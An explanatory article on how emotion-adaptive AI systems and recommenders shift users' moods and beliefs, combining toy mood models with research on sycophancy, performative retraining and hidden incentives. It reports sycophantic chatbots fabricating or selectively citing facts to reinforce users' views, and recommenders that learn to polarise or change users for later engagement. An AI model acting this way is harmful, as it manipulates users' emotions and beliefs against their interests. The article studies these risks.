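# How AI systems that adapt to emotion change the emotions of their users

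## What it means for a system to shape its users' emotions

Many AI systems adjust their output to signs of how their users feel. A voice assistant softens its tone when the speaker sounds tense, a music service picks quieter songs after a stressful day, and a companion chatbot (one that a company offers as a friend, partner or confidant) replies to sadness with sympathy. Such systems are called affect-adaptive, whether or not anyone designed them to read emotion. Their output also changes how users feel, and companies often train the next version on users' reactions. This raises the question of whether these systems push users towards lasting emotional states, particularly those the systems are tuned to respond to.

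A person who feels low most evenings might write to a companion chatbot about it. The chatbot answers gloomy messages with soft, sombre replies, and the person feels understood and keeps writing. Every few weeks the company retrains the chatbot on its logs, favouring the kinds of replies that people answered. A year later the person still feels low most evenings and still writes. The chatbot may have helped this person through a bad year, or it may have kept the low mood going, and the logs could look much the same either way.

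*Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) scores users' messages to companion chatbots, and the chatbots' replies, for a range of emotions. For every emotion, the chatbot's score rose with the user's, by between 0.09 and 0.33 points for each point of the user's. Answering in the user's emotional tone is called mirroring, and here it was fairly weak, with angry messages getting replies that were only slightly angry.

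*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company Chai Research took the first steps toward retraining a chatbot on what keeps people writing. Its app lets people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. From a collection of 50 million partial conversations, the team trained a scoring model to predict, in the simplest version, whether the user would write again after a given reply. The training labels did not include the user's mood. The chatbot then drafted several replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score. In live tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, conversations grew by up to 70%, and retention, the share of users who return on a given later day, rose by more than 30%. The scoring model only picked among the chatbot's drafts and did not change the chatbot itself,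 but the team named retraining the chatbot on fresh conversations as future work.

### Emotions, moods and the signs of them

Affect is a general term for how a person feels. *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) divides affect by duration and intensity, following the psychologist Klaus Scherer. An emotion is a short, intense response to something specific, such as fear at a loud noise. A mood is more diffuse and lasts longer, and a gloomy or irritable person often can't say what the mood is about. Scherer's scheme also includes attitudes, such as liking a band, which are even more stable. The distinction matters here because a product that changed people's moods for months would be much more worrying than a sad film that briefly upset them.

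Two dimensions describe both. Valence is how pleasant a feeling is, and arousal is how activated the person is. Excitement and contentment are both pleasant, but excitement is high in arousal and contentment is low. Panic and gloom are unpleasant feelings that differ in the same way.

A system can look for signs of these states in words, voice, face, body or behaviour. The robot in *Closing the Affective Loop* (Pang, Kennington and Kawahara, 2026) uses words and the face. It looks up each word it recognises in a lexicon of more than 20,000 English words that human raters scored for valence, arousal and dominance (roughly, how much in control a person feels). It also uses a neural network to estimate valence and arousal from camera images of the speaker's face. Voice adds information that a transcript loses. Google's *Advanced audio dialog and generation with Gemini 2.5* explains that the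 model responds to tone because the same words, spoken differently, can lead to very different conversations.

Behaviour is the least obvious channel. A feed that records only clicks and pauses has no emotion detector, but if sad people linger on different posts from cheerful people, a feed that adjusts to lingering is also adjusting to mood. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) accordingly includes both systems built to engage with emotion and systems whose emotional effects emerge from optimisation or scale.

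These are all signs of a feeling, and a system can misread them. Ifländer and colleagues point out that most emotion-recognition datasets sort feelings into a few basic categories, on the contested assumption that people everywhere express them alike. Frustration then gets labeled as anger, and the label omits what the emotion is about, although anger at oneself calls for a different reply than anger at a landlord. Users notice these errors. *Embodied Empathy* (2026) reports a trial, with 16 raters, of a therapy system whose avatars mirrored the user's mood. One participant said that after a correct match "it was really engaging to continue talking", while another saw the avatars react to messages that contained no emotional change.

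A system can strongly affect a user's emotions while its sensors barely register the change. *The Machine Can Say It but Cannot Hear It* (Argasiński, 2026) reports an experiment in which 20 volunteers experienced a virtual-reality bus crash with six scripted events, including an explosion, an aggressive bystander and a victim's miscarriage. Every event made participants feel markedly worse. The average drop in valence was 1.1 to 1.7 times the spread between individuals' drops, which is a large effect. Self-reported arousal did not change. Skin conductance, a standard measure of arousal, rose most clearly at the explosion and hardly at all at the miscarriage, the event that lowered valence most. A system that relied on skin conductance would have missed its own strongest effect. The sample was small, and participants rated their arousal only after each event, so a brief spike could have gone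 unrecorded. A user's words probably track valence better than skin conductance does. Still, "the state that the system responds to" always means the state as the system reads it, and in principle a user could come to write more sadly without feeling any sadder.

### The affective loop

The idea of software that reads emotion and acts on it goes back to Rosalind Picard's 1997 book *Affective Computing*. Researchers in that tradition describe an affective loop in which the system reads the user's emotion, changes it by responding, and reads it again. Argasiński lists typical uses, such as keeping a student engaged, calming the user of a therapeutic app or keeping a game at the right level of challenge. In each case, a designer decides in advance what the user should feel.

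*Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers* (Barthet, Branco and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that builds racing-game tracks to match a target curve of arousal over the course of a race. For each track, a simulated driver produced a predicted arousal curve, based on recordings in which more than 100 people had annotated their own excitement. The program's score was minus the distance between the predicted curve and the target, so a perfect match scored zero. People who tended to get steadily more excited were difficult to keep calm, whatever the track. The emotional goal is visible in the scoring formula, which is seldom true of commercial systems.

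Emotion-aware assistants have since become ordinary products. Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, for developers who build on its Gemini voice models, describes a setting called "affective dialog" that adapts the response style to the speaker's expression and tone. According to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live native audio more widely rolling out on Android*, the assistant might answer a stressed-sounding user in a calmer voice rather than match the user's stress. Text chatbots need no such setting because the words they reply to already convey the user's mood.

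### Three routes by which a system adapts

A system can adapt to emotion within a single conversation, and the adaptation need not last beyond it. *Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) describes a research system that adapts in the middle of an answer. A webcam follows the reader's face, and software converts the expression into probabilities that the reader is engaged, confused, frustrated or bored. Schuchert and Holz treat facial expressions as noisy evidence, so the system responds only when a sign persists. If confusion persists, the language model switches to giving examples or using simpler words at the next sentence boundary.

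Memory lets an AI system carry its adaptation to a user from one conversation to the next. A chatbot that stores notes on earlier conversations can start a new one in the tone in which the last one ended. There is little evidence on this effect. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy (agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests), but that the company had no evidence of a broad increase.

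The remaining route is training on many users, and it works through reward. A reward is a number that training makes the system maximise. In OpenAI's plain account, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them by a set of reward signals, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely in future. The signals can stand for correctness, safety or whether users like the answer. They can also stand for engagement, which here means measured use: clicks, time spent, conversation length, return visits. (Aura's reward also favours "engaged" users, but there the word means attentive, and the system cut interaction time by 21% against ordinary chatbots.)

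A reward can give a system an emotional tone that no one asked for. In *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), one reward counted strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the user's replies. Bots trained on it became extremely supportive and cheerful compared with the others.

Something similar happened by accident in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and, by the company's account, also fuelled anger and reinforced "negative emotions". OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the rollout. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. *What OpenAI Did when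 ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions to different users and compares the results, users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Return visits can therefore shape a chatbot even if they never enter the training reward, because the company uses them to choose which version to release.

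Training differs from the other two routes in whom it affects. One person's bad evenings barely change a model that learns from millions of people, but the finished model reaches every user, including those who never rated a reply. For training to keep the person in the opening example low, sombre replies would have to be rewarded across a large part of the user base, or the model would have to learn which users they are rewarded with.

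### Four claims

The worry about that person bundles together four claims, which need different evidence:

- Influence: the system changes how its users feel.
- Direction: the change runs towards states that the system responds to, or that raise its reward.
- Settling: the new state lasts, and people return to it after something disturbs it.
- Cause: adaptation or training produces the state, rather than who chooses to use the system or the ordinary course of moods.

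Influence is the easiest to establish and does not imply direction. Argasiński's scripted crash changed people's feelings a great deal, but it adapted to nothing and so had no favoured state to move them towards. An assistant that calms stressed callers also has influence, and it moves them away from the state it detected. An engagement reward doesn't fix a direction by itself either. It favours whatever state people are in when they write the longest messages and come back most often, which could be contentment or loneliness. The measures Irvine and colleagues propose (conversation length, requests for a new reply, star ratings and retention) cannot be used to distinguish between the two.

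A change in the expected direction may also fade within an hour. Pang and colleagues, whose robot aims to relieve distress, measured how much less negative a speaker's words became from one turn to the next. The average improvement was 0.34 with the emotion-tracking robot and 0.15 with a version that lacked the tracking. Five people used each version for five minutes, so the study can't show whether the improvement would last a month. Even a lasting mood may not have settled. If a good weekend lifts a person's mood and it sinks back to where it was by Wednesday, the earlier mood looks like what mathematicians call a stable state, one to which a system returns after a small push. A mood that hasn't changed yet is weaker evidence of stability.

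Even a lasting emotional state may have little to do with the chatbot, because people who already feel low may be the ones who seek one out. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and MIT in which the people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This could be because heavy use does harm, but it could equally be because lonely people talk to chatbots more. Normal changes in mood can also make a chatbot look more helpful than it is. People tend to seek comfort when they feel worst, and they usually feel better afterward whatever they do. Even with the robot that lacked emotion tracking, 72% of negative turns were followed by a less negative one. The robot's kind replies may explain some of that improvement, and some may have happened because extreme moods seldom last.

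Random assignment deals with both problems, but comparing a chatbot with no chatbot still leaves the last claim open, since a fixed script with the same warm manner might have had the same effect. It is more informative to compare a system with a copy that doesn't adapt, or with one trained on a different reward. Pang and colleagues came close by removing the emotion scores from their second robot, but it still received the speaker's words, and a language model can infer a good deal about mood from those.

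## Mathematical models of where user and system settle

Whether a person's mood settles over months of talking to a chatbot depends on how strongly the person and the chatbot respond to each other. Researchers can use a model to work out what follows from a set of assumptions before anyone runs a long trial. Most published models of such feedback loops cover tastes, opinions or beliefs, while mathematical work on depression leaves out AI. A toy model that combines mood and AI makes both bodies of research easier to understand.

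### A toy model of mood

This model is only an illustration, and its numbers come from no study. Let m be a person's mood on a scale from −1 (miserable) to 1 (delighted), b the baseline that the mood drifts towards on its own, and a the emotional tone of the system's reply, on the same scale. After each turn of conversation the mood moves like this:

m(t+1) = m(t) + A(b − m(t)) + B(a(t) − m(t))

Each turn, the user's mood moves a fraction A of the way toward their baseline, b, and a fraction B of the way toward the system's tone. Suppose A = 0.1, B = 0.2 and b = −0.2. This user is slightly gloomy by nature, and for gaps of equal size, the system's tone shifts their mood twice as much as their baseline does.

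If the system holds a cheerful tone of 0.6 whatever the person writes, their mood settles at 0.33, where the two pulls on it cancel. This state is stable because any disturbance shrinks by 30% each turn, halving in about two turns. Even without adapting to the person, the system moves them to a new resting mood for as long as they keep using it.

If the system mirrors the person, its tone is a = g × m, where m is the person's mood and g is the strength of the mirroring. At g = 1 the tone always equals the mood, so the system has no pull on it and the person settles at their baseline of −0.2. However, a disturbance takes about seven turns to halve, compared with two when g = 0 and the system always answers in a neutral tone. At g = 1.4 the system answers each mood with a 40% stronger version of it, and the stable state falls to −1, the bottom of the scale. Above g = 1.5 there is no stable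 state, and the mood grows more and more extreme.

| How the system answers | Resting mood | Turns to halve a disturbance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No system (B = 0) | −0.20 | 7 |
| Always neutral (g = 0) | −0.07 | 2 |
| Always cheerful (tone 0.6) | 0.33 | 2 |
| Exact mirroring (g = 1) | −0.20 | 7 |
| Exaggerated mirroring (g = 1.4) | −1.00 | 34 |

Exact mirroring has the same effect as no system at all. Researchers who compared a perfectly mirroring chatbot with no chatbot would therefore be correct to find no difference. If they compared it with a steadier chatbot, they would also be correct to find that mirroring slows recovery.

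Weak mirroring looks fairly harmless in this model. *Illusions of Intimacy* reports mirroring of at most 0.33. That figure is for a single emotion, so it doesn't translate directly into g, but at g = 0.33 the person would settle at −0.09, a little above their baseline, because a reply less gloomy than the person lifts their mood. In the model, people settle below their baseline only when the system's replies express stronger emotion than they feel.

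The case of g = 1.4 is unrealistic because a person at −1 would receive a tone of −1.4, and there is a limit to how sombre a reply can be. A more realistic response levels off, as in a = tanh(g × m), an S-shaped curve that stays close to g × m for mild moods and flattens towards −1 and 1. With this curve and g = 1.4, the person settles at −0.42 instead of −1.

With g = 3, the pulls on the mood cancel at three points: −0.72, 0.07 and 0.55. The outer two are stable and the middle one is a tipping point. Someone who starts at their baseline of −0.2 sinks to −0.72. If good news first lifts the same person to 0.1, they climb to 0.55 and stay there. This is bistability, in which a person has two stable states and a large enough push moves them from one to the other. It arises because the system amplifies mild moods faster than the baseline can correct them, while for strong moods the reply can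 hardly get any stronger and the baseline's pull catches up. With these numbers, the second stable state appears only when g exceeds about 2.1, so the system must exaggerate moods strongly to produce it.

### Tastes and opinions

*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) models a reader's opinion on a political issue with almost the same equation as the toy model. The new opinion is a weighted average of the reader's original opinion, their current opinion and the position of the latest article, which is either −1 or +1. The toy model's numbers correspond to weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2.

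The model adds a news aggregator that learns from readers' clicks. It mostly recommends articles from the side with the better click record, and occasionally one from the other side. The chance that a reader clicks is ½ + ½ × (opinion × position), so a neutral reader clicks on half of all articles and a convinced one clicks on nearly everything they agree with. A neutral reader who by chance clicks on a few more positive articles will then see more of them. If only positive articles followed, this reader's opinion would reach 0.67 under the toy weights, and their chance of clicking would rise from 50% to 83%.

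This aggregator makes people more extreme without being designed to. Its recommendations strengthen readers' opinions, and readers with strong opinions click more. Rossi and colleagues find that recommenders that get more clicks also shift opinions more, and that adding randomness reduces both. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, get a similar result for an algorithm that treats tastes as fixed while its recommendations change them. Under some conditions the algorithm still learns users' tastes correctly, but versions that stick more closely to what has worked so far can polarise users.

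In both the toy model and the aggregator model, people keep some attachment to where they started. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, drop that assumption and get a much starker result. They represent a person's tastes and each item as arrows of length one in a space whose dimensions are features such as genre or theme. The smaller the angle between the arrows, the more the person likes the item. After each recommendation, the person's arrow p moves according to

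new p ∝ p + η(p · q)q

where q is the item, p · q is how much the person likes it, and η sets the size of the step. Someone who likes the item moves towards it, and someone who dislikes it moves away.

Dean and Morgenstern prove that if the system keeps recommending the same item, the person's tastes converge to that item when they liked it at the start, and to its exact opposite when they disliked it. An update never changes the sign of p · q, so a person who starts out liking the item keeps liking it. Each update also divides the tangent of the angle between person and item by 1 + η. With η = 0.2, a person who starts out nearly indifferent, at 80 degrees from the item, is at about 42 degrees after ten recommendations and 8 degrees after twenty. Maximising ratings is therefore almost trivial in this model, because the system only has to find an item the person mildly likes and keep recommending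 it.

The toy mood model and this one predict different effects of a cheerful chatbot on a gloomy user. In the toy model, relentless cheer always lifts the user's mood somewhat. If moods worked like the tastes in Dean and Morgenstern's model, cheer would repel anyone who started out disliking it and leave them gloomier than before. Either outcome seems possible for real people, and an experiment could detect the difference.

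### What retraining converges to

The aggregator learns about one reader at a time. A company that retrains a chatbot on its logs changes the system for everybody, and the changed system then produces the next batch of logs. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the general form of this loop and calls a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. For example, when a bank expects a borrower to default and charges a higher interest rate, the higher rate makes default more likely.

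Write D(θ) for the data that appear when a company deploys a model with parameters θ. A model with parameters θ* is performatively stable if

θ* = argmin over θ of the average loss of θ on D(θ*)

No other model would have made smaller errors on the data that this model's deployment produced. If the company retrains, it gets the same model back.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, the coin comes up heads 60% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each extra point in the forecast adds 0.3 points to the true chance. The first model learns from the 60% coin and forecasts 60%, which raises the true chance to 63%. The retrained model then forecasts 63%, which raises the true chance to 63.9%. With further retraining, the process settles at about 64.3%, where the forecast equals the true chance.

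At that point the forecast is accurate, so retraining has no error to correct, and an engineer could not learn from the logs that the coin used to land heads 60% of the time. A chatbot could end up in the same position with the person who writes to it on bad evenings. Suppose it has learned that this person writes back when its replies are sombre. Suppose also that sombre replies help to keep the person low. Each month's logs will then show that sombre replies get a response. The company would have to try a different tone to discover that it would have led to a different mood.

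A stable point may not be the best one, even by the company's own measure. In the coin example, the model with the lowest average error forecasts a 75% chance of heads. The coin then lands heads only 67.5% of the time, so the forecast is wrong about the odds, but the total error is slightly lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. The objective here therefore rewards changing the outcome. Ordinary retraining doesn't exploit that incentive, because each round treats the latest data as fixed.

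Retraining doesn't always settle, either. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee to a broad class of learning algorithms by allowing the stable result to be a mix of models instead of a single one.

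Retraining can converge even when the model has a large influence on the data, as it probably does for a popular feed. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) illustrates this with a model that predicts how long people will watch a video. Watch time depends partly on the video's quality and partly on the prediction, because the platform gives promising videos a better position. If each predicted minute adds β minutes of actual watching, retraining converges whenever β is below 1 (and not too negative), and the predictions end up proportional to quality. With β = 0.8, they are five times the watch time that quality alone would produce, but they still rank the videos correctly. For larger β, a penalty on large predictions during training restores convergence. Hardt concludes that retraining finds the "stable signal", the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, even when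 that part is weak.

This is more reassuring about the predictions than about the users. The ranking is right only if a better position helps every video equally, and Hardt's more general formula allows the effect to vary between videos. Suppose one video holds viewers for 3 minutes on its merits and has β = 0.2, while another holds them for 2 minutes and has β = 0.6. Retraining settles on predictions of 3.75 and 5 minutes, so the weaker video ranks first. A stable signal also isn't necessarily good. If sad people reliably linger on sad posts, retraining would find that stable signal too.

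### Chatbots that agree too much

In 2026 several groups modelled chatbots directly, prompted by reports of users who became convinced of outlandish ideas over long conversations. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this happens only to users who think carelessly. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning she updates her beliefs as probability theory prescribes. She starts at even odds on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her current beliefs, and the chatbot looks up two relevant facts and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks the fact at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, making something up if necessary.

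Each report shifts the simulated user's odds by a factor of only 1.5, so she needs a surplus of twelve reports on one side to go from even odds to 99% confidence. But she assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so she counts its agreement as evidence. This makes her slightly more confident and more likely to voice the same opinion next time, and the chatbot agrees again. If every reply is sycophantic, half of the simulated users reach 99% confidence in the false answer within 100 rounds, because the outcome depends on which opinion they happened to voice early on. With an impartial chatbot, almost none do. Even when only one reply in ten is sycophantic, the rate is significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

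Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. Forbidding the chatbot from making things up helped, but it could still mislead by choosing which true facts to mention. Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, and it made heavy sycophancy less effective than moderate sycophancy because the user could spot it. With both remedies together, the spirals still occurred, but less often than with neither. When the user had been warned, a chatbot limited to true facts did more damage than one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

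This user has no baseline to return to. Only evidence moves her, and the chatbot supplies all of it. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, put a restoring pull back in. Their variable H is the log-odds of the delusional view over the objective one, so 0 means even odds and 2.2 means about 90% confidence in the delusion. For a user with no prior leaning, it changes at the rate

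dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh(H)

The term aH is the feedback from the chatbot. Its strength, a, is how strongly the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user enjoys the flattery, so there is no feedback if either is zero. The other term is the user's own tendency to return to doubt, where r is the rate at which they would change their mind unaided. The function sinh(H) is close to H near zero and climbs steeply further from zero.

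Near zero, the right-hand side is roughly (a − 2r)H. If a is below 2r, a passing suspicion fades. If a is above 2r, any small leaning grows until the steepening pull stops it, so the user has two stable states, one on each side of zero. With r = 0.5 and a = 2, these are about 90% confidence in the delusion and 90% confidence in the objective view. The toy mood model with the S-shaped reply becomes bistable for the same reason. In both models, bistability requires that small departures grow faster than the person corrects them and that this growth stops further out.

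In this model, strong enough outside evidence can free a trapped user. With the same parameter values, a steady pull of about 0.9 towards the objective view eliminates the delusional state, and the user moves back towards that view. But the chatbot may select the evidence, and if it chooses sources that suit the user's current view, the evidence becomes part of the feedback and deepens the trap. Ghosh and colleagues did not fit their equation to any data, and they made the chatbot's response linear for mathematical convenience, so 0.9 is not a reliable estimate of the threshold in real conversations.

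*Technological folie à deux* (2025) reports about 300 simulations in which paranoia in the user's messages increased paranoia in the chatbot's, and vice versa. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), Mehta, Moore and colleagues fitted a two-way model to real chat logs from 19 people and estimated that the chatbot's own earlier messages contributed most to sustaining delusional content.

### Where chatbots drift without a person

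That estimate suggests that a chatbot's tone has some momentum of its own. Removing the human makes it possible to study the system's half of the loop separately. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had language models debate each other for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. Each debate paired a model with either a copy of itself or a different model. Ko and Geiping turned each reply into a list of numbers that captures its content and style, subtracted the average for the topic, and tracked how these numbers changed over each conversation.

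Copies of the same model started close to the other models, then drifted to a region of their own. Each model's final replies were closer to one another than to those of the nearest other model. The pattern also appeared when Ko and Geiping dropped the debate roles and asked the models to discuss.

The regions differ in emotional tone. A separate language model scored traits of the replies from 0 to 1. Grok 4.1 was the most negative, at 0.31, and agreed least. Nemotron, a small model from Nvidia, scored 0.84 on both intensity and agreement, so its copies tended to endorse each other strongly. Ko and Geiping also cite a 2025 Anthropic finding that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk freely, moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols in at least 90% of conversations. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns the other's warmth slightly intensified,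 which corresponds to mirroring with g a little above 1 in the toy model.

When different models talked to each other, they usually moved towards each other, but by different amounts. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way towards its partner's usual region, and Claude Haiku only 27%. Models became more flattering with GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5 than with copies of themselves. In the toy model's terms, some chatbots are more like the system that holds a fixed tone and others are more like the mirror, and a user's resting mood could depend a good deal on which kind they talk to.

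These experiments involved no people, so B, the strength with which the system's tone pulls on a person's mood, is unknown. The AI models tested are also at least a generation behind current ones. Unlike a second chatbot, a person could stop the drift by changing the subject, ending the conversation or asking the chatbot to be less effusive.

### From beliefs to moods

Strong feelings usually fade, whereas beliefs can build up for years, and a person can be 99% sure of something without any effort. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) argue that models of how recommendations change people should start from effects that psychologists have measured, and that researchers should reject models with implausible predictions. Their example is a user who ends up consuming a single type of content almost all the time, which looks much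 like Dean and Morgenstern's result under a repeated recommendation.

Two of the effects that Curmei and colleagues formalise correspond to the two terms of the toy model. They model mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar, as a step of fixed proportion towards whatever the system shows, like the B term. Hedonic adaptation is the return to a baseline after good or bad events, which the A term represents. Both effects have experimental support. In one study, each additional exposure to a product's shape raised its rating by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. In others, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between the tenth second and the end of the first minute, and enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. However, all of these studies measured how much people liked an item, and most were over within minutes, so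 they provide little evidence about moods over months.

The toy model's A term probably understates adaptation. The baseline counteracts the system's tone, but the tone's effect never weakens, so the change in mood lasts. The change becomes temporary if people instead respond to the difference between the system's tone and the tone they are used to, and if the familiar tone moves a tenth of the way towards the current one each turn. The cheerful system at 0.6 then lifts the gloomy person from −0.2 to about 0.26 after nine or ten turns, but the effect fades, and by turn 50 the mood is within 0.04 of the old baseline.

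Boredom also works against the self-reinforcing loop in Dean and Morgenstern's model. They cite evidence that people tire quickly of recommendations that are too alike, and point out that their model omits this effect. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) use an opinion equation like Rossi and colleagues' and let users decide when to stop clicking. A user who clicks on everything ends up at a fixed mix of their original opinion and the recommended one, as in the toy model. A user who steadily clicks less drifts back to their original opinion, and one who clicks less only after noticing a shift in their opinion can keep that shift within a chosen limit.

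However, the return is built into the equation, because the original opinion never changes. The return also requires the user to notice the change and act on it, which is hard for someone whose mood is sinking. If use rises as mood falls, a possibility none of these models includes, then B is largest when the person is most vulnerable.

Some people's moods may also have two stable states before any system is involved. Rüffer and Schönlein (2026), in *A mathematical model for depression and resilience*, track a person's depressive symptoms s and resilience r, both between 0 and 1, under outside stress e:

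ds/dt = (e(1 + s − r) − sr)(1 − s)s

dr/dt = ((1 − s)r − s)(1 − r)r

In Rüffer and Schönlein's model, stress raises symptoms faster in people with less resilience, and symptoms reduce resilience. For any constant stress between 0 and 1, the equations have two stable end points, called bliss (full resilience, no symptoms) and despair (the reverse). A period of heavier stress can move a person across the boundary between the conditions that lead to bliss and those that lead to despair, and they may then keep getting worse after the stress has eased. The model reproduces only the general shape of typical courses of depression, such as chronic illness, recovery and delayed onset. It has no term for treatment or good events, so it can't represent a chatbot that helps.

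If depression does work like this, a chatbot that lowered someone's mood for a few weeks could be enough, because the person's own dynamics would keep their mood low even after the chatbot stopped lowering it. Adaptation would then protect people less than it does in the toy model, where everyone has a single baseline to return to.

The evidence for two states is suggestive. According to *Major depressive disorder as a nonlinear dynamic system*, patients describe their normal state and their depressive episodes as distinct, and an earlier study found that signs of slowing recovery predicted shifts in depressed patients' moods. In theory, a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. *A network perspective on suicidal behavior* gives the example of hopelessness, which normally rises and falls quickly but would linger in someone near a tipping point. *Anticipating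 the direction of symptom progression using critical slowing down* examined whether slowing also shows if a person is about to get better or worse, and found tentative support when the coming change was large. But slow recovery doesn't prove that there is a tipping point. In the toy model, exaggerated mirroring lengthens recovery from 2 turns to 34, even though the person still has only one stable state.

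## Training that rewards changing the user

The toy model takes as given that the chatbot mirrors with some strength g and that the person's mood follows. In a real product, training largely sets the chatbot's behaviour, and it can favour replies that change people even though nobody asked for such replies. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a chatbot's reward is the number of messages a person sends, and that a contented person sends five an evening while a lonely person sends eight. One kind of reply irritates a contented person, who sends two fewer messages tonight, but it also leaves them lonely for the next 30 evenings. Training that counts only tonight's messages makes such replies rarer, but training that counts the whole month makes them more common, because each one brings in a net 88 extra messages.

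The month-long objective creates an incentive to influence, meaning that the system scores higher if it changes the user. Whether the system learns to change the user depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward.

### Short-sighted learners and planners

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when algorithms act on incentives to change users. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change in an algorithm's input data that the algorithm itself causes. For example, suppose a news site rates its recommender on how well it predicts clicks. The rating rises if the recommender gets better at modeling readers, but it also rises if the recommender makes readers more predictable or drives away the unpredictable ones. The recommender therefore has an incentive to change its readers. The incentive is hidden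 if the recommender would not learn to exploit it, however long it trained.

Krueger and colleagues built two tests simple enough that a learner should exploit any incentive that isn't hidden from it. In one, the learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one number adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in that round, but it makes the other number exactly zero in the next round, and so perfectly predictable.

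The other test is a game in which the learner plays against its own past self. Its reward depends on its current choice and its previous one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns the learner half a point more in the current round and a full point less in the next. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the current round, so it should defect. Cooperating would mean giving up reward now for better circumstances later, like the chatbot that gets two fewer messages tonight in exchange for a lonelier user.

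Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time, so short-sightedness offers some protection, but it is not fully dependable. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, failed the game in three of five runs. It cooperated 80 to 90% of the time, although it too counted only the current round. Because it usually repeated its last action, its data mostly showed cooperation following cooperation (which earns 0) and defection following defection (−0.5), which made the immediate advantage of defecting hard to detect.

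A learner that plans ahead has a clear incentive to change the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied one that recommends political articles. They define user tampering by a causal path in which a recommendation changes the user's opinions, the changed opinions lead to more clicks, and the clicks raise the reward. A system exploits this path if it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations couldn't change opinions.

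The simulated users each receive 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance. After training with Q-learning, the recommender was identifying a left-wing user's politics for roughly the first quarter of the recommendations. In the second quarter it mostly sent right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. It then collected clicks from users who had become more polarised.

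A rough calculation shows how changing the user can increase total clicks. Showing eight right-wing articles in place of left-wing ones loses 2.4 clicks on average. If they raise the user's click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to 75%, each later left-wing article gains an average of 0.35 clicks, so the recommender makes up the loss after seven and is well ahead after fifteen. A learner that optimizes only for immediate clicks would not count these later gains.

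The recommender tampered with every user except the centrist. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, citing studies in which exposure to opposing views hardened people's positions. The simulation therefore shows that a planner will find such an effect if it exists, but shows little about how strong the effect is in people. If some people's moods have two stable states, as in Rüffer and Schönlein's model of depression, changing a user's mood for the sake of later reward could work unusually well, because one push would have a lasting effect.

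### Selection brings the incentive back

A company could try to avoid the problem by training only short-sighted systems. Krueger and colleagues found that this can fail if another process selects among them. They used population-based training, which trains many learners at once and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The reward stayed the same and each learner was still short-sighted, but learners in large populations often failed both tests. They failed more often when selection was more frequent.

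This is partly because selection is based on a longer period than learning is. But the learners failed the game even when selection was based on a single round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current score already includes the benefit of that earlier choice.

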